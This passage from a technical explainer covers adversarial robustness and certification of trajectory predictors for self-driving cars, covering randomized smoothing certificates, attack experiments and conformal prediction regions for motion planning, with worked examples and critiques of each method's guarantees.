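By the plain average, the team should fix the harmless error first.

If the derivative is taken at the forecast position, a forecast that wrongly puts a cyclist far from the car gets a small weight, even though this may be the most dangerous error. The weights are also specific to one planner, so a score does not carry over to a car with a different planner.

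Cao's team found that their attack raised AgentFormer's plain ADE by 85 percent and its planning-aware ADE by 49 percent, which suggests that much of the extra error fell where it mattered less for planning. They also ran two planners on the resulting forecasts. One, a rule-based planner, collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it followed a single plan for six seconds, and in 12 when it replanned every half-second. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react, so some of those collisions might not happen on a real road.

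An attack can also be dangerous while barely changing the displacement error. In another experiment, Schumann's team searched for a left turn that would hit the oncoming self-driving car while keeping the forecast close to the original, harmless one. About 72 percent of the altered turns ended in a collision. The largest change to each past path averaged 5 to 7 centimetres, and the ADE against the recorded future was 0.105 to 0.123 metres, about the same as without an attack.

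It's debatable whether this is a fault in the predictor. The driver's earlier movement was almost identical to a harmless turn, and the driver did something different only after the forecast. In the remaining 1.2 seconds, an extra 2 m/s² of acceleration would move a car 1.4 metres, which can decide whether two cars touch. No predictor could reliably tell the two drivers apart in advance. A predictor could only give a forecast wide enough to include both, and the planner would have to leave room for the more dangerous one.

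The two kinds of error also change by different amounts on real, unaltered movements. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) took about 45,000 Waymo scenes and held back the 15 percent in which other road users posed the greatest potential danger to the self-driving car. They trained five predictors on the rest. The predictors' final error was on average 11 percent higher on the held-back scenes than on familiar ones. The share of scenes in which a forecast path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path was 26 percent higher.

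When Navarro and colleagues instead held back unusual road layouts, the final displacement error rose by 13 percent, but this collision rate fell by 5 percent. The held-back roads were mostly long and straight, with few places where paths cross. By displacement error alone, the unfamiliar roads look slightly harder for the predictors than the dangerous scenes.

Percentage increases can also be misleading. AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45 percent in the dangerous scenes, the largest relative increase of any model, but this was a rise from 2.2 to 3.2 percent. The rate for Wayformer, which had the smallest displacement errors, rose from 5.2 to 6.6 percent.

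## Certified trajectory prediction by randomized smoothing

An adversarial search can miss the change to a road user's observed path that most damages the forecast. A certificate limits how wrong or how different the forecast can become under any change up to a given size, called the certified radius.

Randomized smoothing is the most practical way to get such certificates for large neural networks. It runs a network on many noisy copies of one input and combines the results. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to predicting where pedestrians will walk.

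### From noisy copies to one forecast

The predictors in Bahari's experiments take nine past positions and forecast the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. Smoothing works with an existing predictor and doesn't require retraining it:

1. Add random noise to the observed path. Each of the 18 coordinates gets its own draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Pass the noisy path through a denoiser, a small network trained to remove noise from recorded paths.
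3. Run the predictor on the result.
4. Repeat until there are 100 forecasts.
5. For each future coordinate, take the median of the 100 values.

The medians form the smoothed forecast. The noise is much larger than the changes it is meant to protect against. Bahari's team used values of σ from 0.08 to 0.4 metres, while a person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about half a metre between observations, so the denoiser is important. It reduced noise of 0.24 metres to 0.14 metres, slightly better than the best of three standard filters.

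### Why two percentiles bound the forecast

Let f(x + ε) be one coordinate of the forecast, such as how far forward the pedestrian will be after 4.8 seconds, when noise ε is added to the observed path x. For any value a, let p be the probability that f(x + ε) is at most a. If the observed path changes by δ, whose length is at most R, the median forecast stays at or below a as long as that probability is still at least one half. The task is therefore to calculate how far the probability can fall.

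The noise has the same bell shape around the old path and the new one, with the centres at most R apart. The probability falls most if a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the inputs with forecasts up to a from all the others, and δ points towards the others. Only the noise along δ then matters. It has standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old centre, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the centre R closer to the boundary leaves a probability of:

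Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

No predictor can do worse than this, however erratic it is. The expression is at least one half when p ≥ Φ(R/σ). The lowest value of a that qualifies is therefore the quantile of the original noisy forecasts at Φ(R/σ). The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit:

q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ median forecast for x + δ ≤ q(Φ(R/σ)), for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Detection as Regression* to certify the boxes that object detectors draw. Bahari's team applies it to each future coordinate separately.

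With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.28 metres, R/σ is 0.357, and the limits are the quantiles at Φ(−0.357) ≈ 0.36 and Φ(0.357) ≈ 0.64. Suppose the 100 noisy forecasts of a pedestrian's final position, once sorted, contain these values (invented figures):

| Coordinate | 36th value (m) | Median (m) | 64th value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Sideways | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The smoothed forecast is 4.0 metres forward and 0.1 metres sideways. If the observed path changes by up to R, the forecast stays inside a box 0.8 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. Half the box's diagonal is ½√(0.8² + 1.2²) ≈ 0.72 metres. Bahari and colleagues report the same average half-diagonal for a predictor called EqMotion at this σ.

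If the pedestrian ends up 4.5 metres forward and 0.9 metres sideways, the final displacement error (FDE) is 0.94 metres. The certified FDE is the distance from that position to the farthest point of the box, which is 1.66 metres here.

The radius R applies to the change in the whole path, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A radius of 0.1 metres therefore allows a shift of 10 centimetres in one position, or 3.3 centimetres in all nine positions. An attack that moved every position by 25 centimetres would change the path by 0.75 metres on this measure, far more than the certified radius.

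A larger σ brings the two percentiles closer together, from the 11th and 89th at σ = 0.08 metres to the 40th and 60th at σ = 0.4 metres. More noise also hides more of the pedestrian's motion, which makes the forecast worse. In the experiments, raising σ narrowed the bounds but increased the error. The denoiser eased this trade-off. At an FDE of 1.2 metres, it reduced the box's half-diagonal from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

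Taking the mean of the noisy forecasts instead of the median gives much looser bounds. The mean's bounds depend on the full range of values the predictor can output, because a few extreme forecasts can shift a mean a long way. If a coordinate can lie between −10 and 10 metres and its mean is zero, the same R and σ give bounds of ±2.8 metres, even if nearly all the forecasts agree to within a few centimetres.

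The proof also assumes exact percentiles, which would take infinitely many noisy forecasts to compute. The 64th of 100 sorted values falls below the true 64th percentile about half the time, which makes the upper limit too tight. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by drawing 2,000 samples and using more extreme ranks, to get 99.999 percent confidence in each limit. With 100 samples, their formula would replace the 36th and 64th values with roughly the 25th and 76th, for 99 percent confidence in each limit. The algorithm in the supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* does not include this correction, so its bounds are estimates of the guaranteed ones.

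### Results for four predictors

Bahari's team smoothed four predictors and tested them on recordings of people in crowded places, with R = 0.1 metres:

| Predictor | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified FDE (m) | Collision rate, smoothed (%) | Certified collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 46 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0 | 49 |
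| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3 | 53 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6 | 57 |

Smoothing increased EqMotion's error by just 2 centimetres. But if each position changes by a few centimetres, the certificate guarantees only that the error will not exceed 2.07 metres.

The collision rate is the share of cases in which the forecast path runs into the path another pedestrian actually took. The certified rate is the share in which another pedestrian was somewhere inside the bounds. A certified rate of 57 percent means that the certificate can't rule out a collision in 57 percent of cases, not that small tracking errors would make most forecasts collide. Such a guarantee is of limited help to a planner that has to decide whether a gap between two people is wide enough.

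EqMotion had the smallest error and D-Pool had the smallest certified error, so Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. The table is weak evidence for this, since the two certified errors differ by only 7 centimetres and smoothing reduced D-Pool's accuracy more. Comparing the models at equal accuracy is fairer and supports the same conclusion, because D-Pool had narrower bounds than EqMotion or AutoBot wherever the smoothed FDE was below 1.25 metres.

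A certified error can be large because the predictor is fragile or because the bound is too loose. An attack in the supplement helps distinguish the two. Changes with a total length of at most 0.1 metres raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, while the smoothed version's certified FDE on the same kind of data was 1.87 metres. The original model's worst case is therefore at least 1.73 metres, and much of the certified figure reflects real fragility. The comparison doesn't show that smoothing improved the worst case, because 1.87 is an upper limit for the smoothed model and 1.73 is a lower limit for the original.

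These figures also apply only if the tracker misplaces just one person. When the noise applied to everyone in the scene, half the box's diagonal grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same FDE. The extra computing time is modest because a graphics card processes the noisy copies in parallel. On a consumer card, one forecast took 0.07 seconds without smoothing and 0.1 seconds with 100 copies.

### TrajRS: how much change a correct forecast can survive

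Bahari's method fixes the size of the change and calculates how far the forecast can move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, instead fix the largest acceptable error and calculate how much change the forecast can survive. They call a forecast safe if its average displacement error (ADE) against the recorded future is at most s. If a noisy copy of the observed path gives a safe forecast with probability p, then after a change of length R that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), as before. More than half of the noisy forecasts therefore stay safe for any change shorter than:

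R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.3 metres and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.3 × 1.28 ≈ 0.38 metres. Cohen's team proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the radius also depends on how many noisy copies the tester runs. Suppose all n copies give safe forecasts. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, p could still be as low as α^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. The largest radius that anyone can certify is then:

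R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.3 metres, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all safe | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.14 |

Using a hundred times as many samples as in the second row extends the radius by only about half. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 copies with these settings to certify forecasts for one pedestrian outside a hotel. The smoothed versions of two predictors, Trajectron++ and MID, got a radius of 0.73 metres at every error limit from 2 to 5 metres. This is essentially the cap, since the formula gives 0.729 metres when α is halved, as for a two-sided confidence interval. Both models therefore passed every trial, so the result can't show which is more robust. The other two models fell short of the cap, so their radii do reflect how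 robust they are. AgentFormer got no certificate at an error limit of 2 metres, a radius of 0.25 metres at a limit of 3 metres, and a radius of 0.70 metres at a limit of 5 metres.

This was the stricter of two tests in the paper because it covered all of a predictor's possible forecasts. A noisy copy counted as safe only if the tester could be confident that at least 99 percent of its forecasts were within the limit. With 1,000 forecasts for each of 1,000 copies, certifying one pedestrian required a million forecasts. The easier test counted only the best of 20 candidate paths. On 500 recorded samples per dataset, the share of forecasts certified this way stayed above the share the unsmoothed models got right under attack, until the radius reached the cap.

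An error limit of 2 metres is lenient for a self-driving car. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at 0.75 metres per second and the model predicts that she will stand still. After 4.8 seconds she is 3.6 metres into the road, but the average displacement error (ADE) is 1.95 metres, so the prediction counts as safe.

### TrajPAC: testing the predictor as it is

Both smoothing methods certify a new, smoothed predictor and don't show how the original behaves. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tests the original. Its method draws thousands of slightly altered paths, shifting every coordinate by up to 3 centimetres, and records the forecast error for each one. It then fits a linear formula to these errors, with a margin λ just wide enough to cover all the samples. If the formula's highest value plus λ stays below the error limit, the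 answer is "yes". If it doesn't, and the program finds an altered path whose actual forecast error breaks the limit, the answer is "no". Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

For an error rate ε and a significance level η, the number of samples K has to satisfy:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

Here T is the number of past positions and N is the number of neighbours. With both ε and η at 0.01 and T = 8, a pedestrian walking alone requires 4,322 samples, and a pedestrian with ten neighbours requires 36,322. For MID, a slow model, 10,000 samples took about 20 hours.

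The guarantee also differs from that of smoothing, which covers every change within the radius. With 99 percent confidence, the formula and its margin hold for all but 1 percent of randomly drawn changes. That may be good enough for random tracking errors, but an attacker would look for a path in the remaining 1 percent. The difference may be small in practice, since an attack on two of the predictors never broke the limit in the cases with a "yes".

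TrajPAC's most useful contribution may be its two definitions. A predictor has label robustness if its forecasts stay close to what the pedestrian really did, and pure robustness if they stay close to its own original forecast. TrajPAC set the limit at 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. In at least two of the 15 recorded cases, the predictor MemoNet had pure robustness but not label robustness, so its forecasts were stable but wrong. Bahari's bounds limit how far forecasts move from the original forecast, whereas TrajRS certifies how close they stay to the true path.

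### An attack test at German roundabouts

A smoothed predictor may resist attacks much larger than any certificate covers, and only an experiment can show whether it does. Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran one on Trajectron++, using their attack on the roundabout recordings. They averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies and calculated no certificate. In some versions they added the noise to the vehicle's positions, and in others to its acceleration and steering, so that the noisy path was one a car could drive. They also tried training the predictor on noisy paths. With σ = 0.25 metres and attacks limited to 0.25 metres, they measured:

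| Noise added to | Noise in training too? | ADE without attack (m) | ADE under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.116 | 4.989 |
| Positions | No | 0.341 | 1.405 |
| Positions | Yes | 0.300 | 1.171 |
| Acceleration and steering | No | 0.533 | 2.822 |
| Acceleration and steering | Yes | 0.376 | 0.487 |

Smoothing removed most of the error caused by the attacks, but even the best version roughly tripled the error on ordinary forecasts. With noise on the positions and no retraining, smoothing adds 0.225 metres to the error on ordinary paths and removes 3.584 metres from the error on attacked ones. It therefore lowers the average error only if more than about 6 percent of paths resemble the attacks. A team might still accept smoothing if such paths were much rarer, because a few errors of 5 metres can matter more than many of 30 centimetres.

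The benefit also depended on the settings. Without retraining, smoothing with noise of σ = 1 metre on acceleration and steering doubled the error under attack to 10.604 metres. A second predictor, ADAPT, did best with a small amount of the same type of noise, which lowered its error from 0.655 to 0.541 metres under attack and from 0.537 to 0.494 metres without an attack.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the search for attacks targeted the smoothed predictor or only the original. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the average of the noisy forecasts, so if the search targeted only the original, the table overstates the defence's strength.

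### When the road user has two options

Smoothing can also do harm when a road user might do one of two very different things. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van, and of 100 noisy forecasts, 60 put him 2 metres to the left of its centre as he passes and 40 put him 2 metres to the right. The mean is 0.4 metres left of centre, which is inside the van. The median is 2 metres to the left, a path he might take. But the 64th value, counting from the left, is 2 metres to the right, so the certified range runs across the whole van.

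Bahari's team certifies each of a predictor's candidate paths separately. With 20 candidates, EqMotion's final displacement error (FDE) fell to 0.39 metres and its certified FDE to 1.38 metres. Both figures are for the candidate with the lowest certified FDE, which a car can't identify in advance.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the noisy forecasts into groups, trims outliers, and averages within each group. Each group's share of the forecasts becomes its probability. For the cyclist, the output would be two paths with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent.

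The test used 200 recordings from a driving simulator, in which a driver either turned left in front of an oncoming car or waited for it. The oncoming car went ahead if the predictor gave more than a 95 percent probability that the driver would wait. Both vehicles went in 2.5 percent of cases with the grouped method, 7.5 percent with a plain average and 16.5 percent with a trimmed average. Trimming did worst because it discarded the less likely manoeuvre as an outlier, which made the predictions overconfident. A full comparison would also count how often each version made the oncoming car wait unnecessarily.

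The guarantee gets weaker as the number of groups grows, because it must allow for a small change in the input moving forecasts between groups as well as within them.

### Stable, but not necessarily right

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people infer too much from certificates. A certificate shows that small alterations to the input won't change the output, but the output may already be wrong, and an input that somebody has already altered can also get a certificate. Their example is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input and so gets a certificate for all of them.

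A trajectory predictor can fail in the same way. For example, a predictor might ignore a cyclist's movement and always forecast travel in the direction of the lane at 5 metres per second. Noise in the observed path would not change its forecast, so Bahari's bounds would shrink to a point. But if the cyclist were riding the wrong way at that speed, the forecast would be off by 30 metres after three seconds.

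TrajRS would not certify that forecast, because it compares each forecast with the true future. For the same reason, it can't run in a moving car, where nobody knows the true future yet. In the best-of-20 test, it even uses the recorded outcome to choose which path to output. TrajRS can certify a predictor on recorded cases, and how far those results apply to new traffic depends on how well the recordings represent it.

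Nor does a certificate for one cyclist extend to another who behaves differently. Take two cyclists who are now at the same point, after riding at 5 metres per second in opposite directions. Their positions were 4 metres apart one observation ago (0.4 seconds), 8 metres apart two observations ago, and so on. Over nine positions, the distance between the two paths is:

4 × √(1² + 2² + … + 8²) ≈ 57 metres

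That is 570 times Bahari's radius. A certificate for a cyclist riding with traffic does not apply to one riding against it.

The radius should be no larger than the errors that the sensors and tracker really make, because the method treats every change inside it as an error to ignore. A larger radius could also include unusual behaviour that a good predictor should respond to. Suppose a cyclist starts to swerve, and his last three observed positions are 10, 30 and 60 centimetres to the left of where they would otherwise have been. The change has a length of 0.68 metres, which is inside the 0.73 metres that TrajRS certified for the pedestrian outside the hotel. A certificate of that size for this cyclist would guarantee that most noisy forecasts stay near the path he would have taken without the swerve, even though the swerve is real.

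### Certifying against tracking noise

The method is best suited to small position errors. *RealTraj* (2024) says perception errors are unavoidable in real use and can make forecasts significantly worse. In one of Bahari's examples, the path from a real detector and tracker shifted the original predictor's forecast a long way, while the smoothed forecast stayed inside its bounds.

An engineer could set the radius from measurements of the tracker. If the tracker's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in each coordinate, 95 percent of nine-position paths have a total error below 0.27 metres. With that radius and σ = 0.28 metres, the certificate must span about the 17th to the 83rd percentile, compared with the 36th to the 64th for a radius of 0.1 metres. The smaller radius would suit only a tracker with errors of about 2 centimetres.

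The bounds contain the forecasts that the predictor could have made from a slightly different track, but they may not contain the pedestrian's true future position. Planning around her true position requires regions that contain it with a stated probability, which conformal prediction aims to provide. Wide bounds can still be a warning that the forecast depends on centimetres the tracker can't measure reliably, and a car could slow down in response. Cullen and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that, with current certificates, only the absence of a certificate is a dependable signal. Schumann and colleagues suggest giving the planner the spread of the noisy forecasts as a measure of uncertainty, though they haven't tested this.

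Some of the benefit doesn't require a certificate. In a simulated crowd, noise in the observed paths raised a robot's collision rate from 13.1 to 21.0 percent, and Bahari's denoiser alone reduced it to 15.1 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, 2026) instead gives the predictor an estimate of how uncertain each observed position is, so that it can rely less on the uncertain ones.

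None of these certificates covers a broken track, because the proofs assume that every past position is present and only slightly wrong. That assumption did not hold in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes.

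## Prediction regions with guaranteed coverage: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to estimate how far a pedestrian might be from the forecast position. Its guarantee is about coverage, the probability that the true outcome falls inside the predicted region. The method works with any predictor, though an inaccurate one produces large regions.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to steer a simulated car among pedestrians, and several later planners build on theirs. The basic procedure has three steps:

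1. Run the predictor on n recorded cases that it was not trained on, and measure the distance between each predicted position and the actual one.
2. Sort these errors and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable probability of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Draw a circle with that error as its radius around each new predicted position, and choose a path that stays outside the circle.

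### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the n calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition. If we ignore ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the errors. It is no larger than the radius r exactly when its rank is at most k, so:

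P(new error ≤ r) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 calibration errors and δ = 0.05, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the car stays at least 1.4 metres from each predicted position, plus whatever safety distance the engineers want. The new error is equally likely to have any of 100 ranks, and for 95 of them the pedestrian is inside the circle of that radius around the predicted position. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, k would be larger than n, and only an infinite radius would give a 95 percent guarantee.

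The 95 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in twenty gives a radius whose true coverage is below 91 percent.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 49,787 vehicle movements from nuScenes. The study forecast each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading, and drew 1,000 calibration cases at random in each of 1,000 trials. With a 90 percent target, average coverage was 90.1 percent, but only 55 percent of trials reached the target. Using a slightly higher rank raised that share to nearly 100 percent and increased the average radius of the prediction circle from 24.0 to 26.2 metres. Circles of either size are wider than most roads, largely because the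 predictor is so simple.

### Several moments at once

A planner needs the regions to contain the pedestrian at every step of the forecast, so Lindemann and colleagues divide δ equally among the T steps. The probability of at least one miss is then at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, T × δ/T = δ. This method is simple but needs a lot of data. For ten steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.005, which requires at least 199 calibration cases, so 99 are no longer enough.

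A single score for the whole path avoids this problem. Suppose the engineers expect typical errors of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds. A recorded case with errors of 0.4, 1.2 and 1.5 metres has ratios of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, and its score is the largest of these, 1.2. If the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 2, circles with radii of 1, 2 and 3 metres have a 95 percent probability of covering all three positions. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses an optimiser to weight the errors so that the regions are smaller. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) extends the score to several objects, but points out that the guarantee covers only the listed objects and times. It doesn't cover the moments in between, or whether the vehicle can respond in time.

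Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at an intersection with four pedestrians. They used 1,500 calibration runs and divided δ = 0.05 among 30 half-second steps, so the radius of each step's prediction region was the second-largest of 1,500 errors. The car violated its safety distance in one of 100 test runs, which is consistent with the 5 percent limit.

The experiment supports the proof less strongly than it appears to. The runs lasted 30 seconds, but the calibration covered only 15. For each forecast length, the planner used the smallest radius calculated for any moment of the run. The planner could also relax the distance rule when it found no path that satisfied the rule, but the proof assumes that such a path always exists.

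### Full coverage for most cyclists and none for the rest

Overall coverage averages the coverage for each kind of road user, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose 46 of 1,000 cyclists ride against traffic, as in Tempe's bike lanes. If the regions contain 950 of the 954 who ride with traffic but none of the other 46, whom the car is most likely to hit, coverage is still exactly 95 percent and the guarantee holds.

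This could easily happen with a predictor that relies on the direction of the lane. Its errors might be about a metre for most cyclists and 30 metres for those riding the wrong way. If 4.6 percent of the errors in a large calibration set were about 30 metres, the 95th percentile would fall among the largest of the other errors. The region would then have a radius of a metre or two and be centred on a position on the wrong side of the cyclist. If 6 percent rode the wrong way, the radius would jump to about 30 metres for everyone, and the car could hardly move.

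The same thing happens in medicine. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a skin-image classifier that met its overall target but covered melanoma, a dangerous cancer, less often than promised. Harmless moles, which are much more common, were covered more often than the target required.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

The guarantee also fails if the car's behaviour changes what pedestrians do. Lindemann and colleagues assume it doesn't, which they consider approximately true when the car drives conservatively. But people who cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so prediction errors recorded around slow cars are not exchangeable with errors around fast ones. Smaller regions would let the car drive faster, which would make those regions out of date.

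Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the car's plan in stages. The car starts with a radius known to be safe, and the engineers calibrate on how pedestrians respond to that plan. Before each change of plan, they add a margin:

new radius = measured radius + β × (largest change in the car's controls)

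β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's planned acceleration. As an invented example, if the measured radius is 1.2 metres, β is 0.5 metres per m/s², and the new plan changes acceleration by at most 0.6 m/s², the new radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 metres.

The method requires knowing β and a safe starting radius in advance. It also assumes that reactions change smoothly. But a pedestrian at the kerb may switch from waiting to walking because the car is very slightly slower, and a β large enough to allow for that could make the margin useless.

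### Wider regions for a stated amount of change

Long and colleagues tested a method that allows for more general changes from the calibration data. Each error may be up to η metres larger than in calibration, and a share ρ of cases may have arbitrarily large errors. The radius is then roughly the 1 − δ + ρ quantile of the calibration errors, plus η.

They calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that turned, again with a target of 90 percent:

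| Allowance | Coverage of turning vehicles (%) | Trials that reached 90% coverage (%) | Radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 0 | 20.3 |
| η = 8 m | 91.8 | 96.6 | 31.1 |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 5%, average guarantee | 90.5 | 65.7 | 30.2 |
| η = 5 m, ρ = 5%, guarantee for 90% of calibration sets | 96.9 | 100 | 36.7 |

The allowance worked, but somebody had to choose its size, and Long and colleagues say estimating it from data is an open problem. For turning vehicles, 90 percent of errors were below 29.7 metres, so engineers with recordings of turns could have set nearly the same radius directly.

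The share ρ also has to be smaller than δ. If a car was calibrated on data with no wrong-way cyclists and then moved to Changsha, where 13.7 percent of cyclists at peak hours rode against traffic, ρ could not be large enough to account for them under a 5 percent target. The engineers would have to set η to about 30 metres instead.

Changing only the city, between Boston and Singapore, had almost no effect in this experiment. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other, probably because a constant-speed forecast learns nothing about a city. The neural predictor that Feng and colleagues moved between the same two cities did considerably worse in the city it wasn't trained on.

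### Adjusting after misses

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability and adjusted the regions as results came in. After each forecast, the program updates its working value of δ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − missₜ)

The value of missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next region. A hit raises it by 0.00025. If δₜ falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and the next forecast can't miss, so δₜ can never drift far. It follows that the share of misses over T forecasts differs from δ by at most:

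(0.95 + 0.005)/(0.005 × T) = 191/T

This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. But bringing the limit down to one percentage point takes 19,100 forecasts, or more than two and a half hours at two forecasts a second. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the stream. The prediction regions can therefore miss every wrong-way cyclist if hours of easy driving keep the average up.

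The adjustment may also come too late. Starting from δₜ = 0.05, the region becomes infinite only after eleven misses in a row, which take 5.5 seconds at two forecasts a second. The car and the oncoming cyclist in the first section's example would meet in 2.9 seconds. Faster updates would help, but the program can't score a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) built the method into a planner and simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee. The planner remained able to find a permitted path in 83.8 percent of 1,000 runs with δ = 0.025, and in 80.9 percent with δ = 0.05. In those runs, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99 percent of the time. A simpler method that treated the errors as normally distributed found a path in about 97 percent of runs and avoided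 the frisbee in all of them, but kept farther from it. Dixit and colleagues attribute their planner's failures to find a path to sudden changes in the size of the prediction regions. A car left without a permitted path would need a backup such as emergency braking, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Separate calibration for each group

The most direct way to guarantee coverage for wrong-way cyclists is to calibrate on them alone. The guarantee then holds for them as a group, but every group needs its own data. If a group has fewer than 1/δ − 1 cases, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) sets its threshold to infinity. The alternative is to use the group's largest error as the threshold, but *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) shows that this gives coverage of only n/(n + 1) for a group of n cases. Nine wrong-way cyclists would be enough for 90 percent coverage but not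 for 95 percent.

At Tempe's rate, an engineer would have to record about 410 cyclists to get the 19 wrong-way riders needed for δ = 0.05. If one cyclist in a thousand rode the wrong way, it would take 19,000. For classes that have no calibration data, *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to estimate thresholds from descriptions of the classes. It guarantees only overall coverage, not coverage for any particular rare class.

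The car must also be able to identify a road user's group before it makes the forecast. It can do this for cyclists already riding the wrong way, once the tracker has established their direction, but not for cyclists who are about to swerve.

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrated separately for four kinds of scene in nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of driving. They used a neural predictor called GameFormer and forecasts of eight seconds. The table gives the share of cases covered at every step, and the average area of the region in square metres:

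| Scene | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 96.9%, 96 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8%, 41 m² | 92.8%, 118 m² | 96.5%, 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7%, 69 m² | 88.3%, 233 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0%, 303 m² | 91.6%, 691 m² | 95.8%, 1,313 m² |

Coverage was close to the target or above it, except for lane changes, where it fell slightly short at the two stricter levels. The main problem is the size of the regions. At intersections, 95 percent coverage required an average area equal to a square 36 metres on each side. A case also counted as covered if the true path stayed inside the region around any one of the predictor's candidate paths, so a planner would have to avoid all of those regions.

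The groups are also broad. The "roundabout" group consists of scenes that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas. A wrong-way cyclist could appear in any of the four groups, so calibrating by scene type does not guarantee coverage for wrong-way cyclists.

### Calibrating the car's clearance

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates the clearance of the path that the planner chose, because a car that knows how much room its path will leave doesn't need to know exactly where everyone will be. The score is the clearance expected when the car made the plan minus a conservative measure of the clearance it would actually have had over the next four seconds. If the 90 percent threshold for this score is 0.5 metres and a new plan has an expected clearance of 2 metres, the method certifies a clearance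 of at least 1.5 metres.

The test used 300 nuPlan driving sessions with a 90 percent coverage target. When the planner considered only one predicted future, the correction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7 percent of the paths were certified as free of contact. When it averaged the clearance over the worst of many predicted futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share of certified paths rose to 87.3 percent. Coverage was between 93.3 and 96.7 percent across the versions tested.

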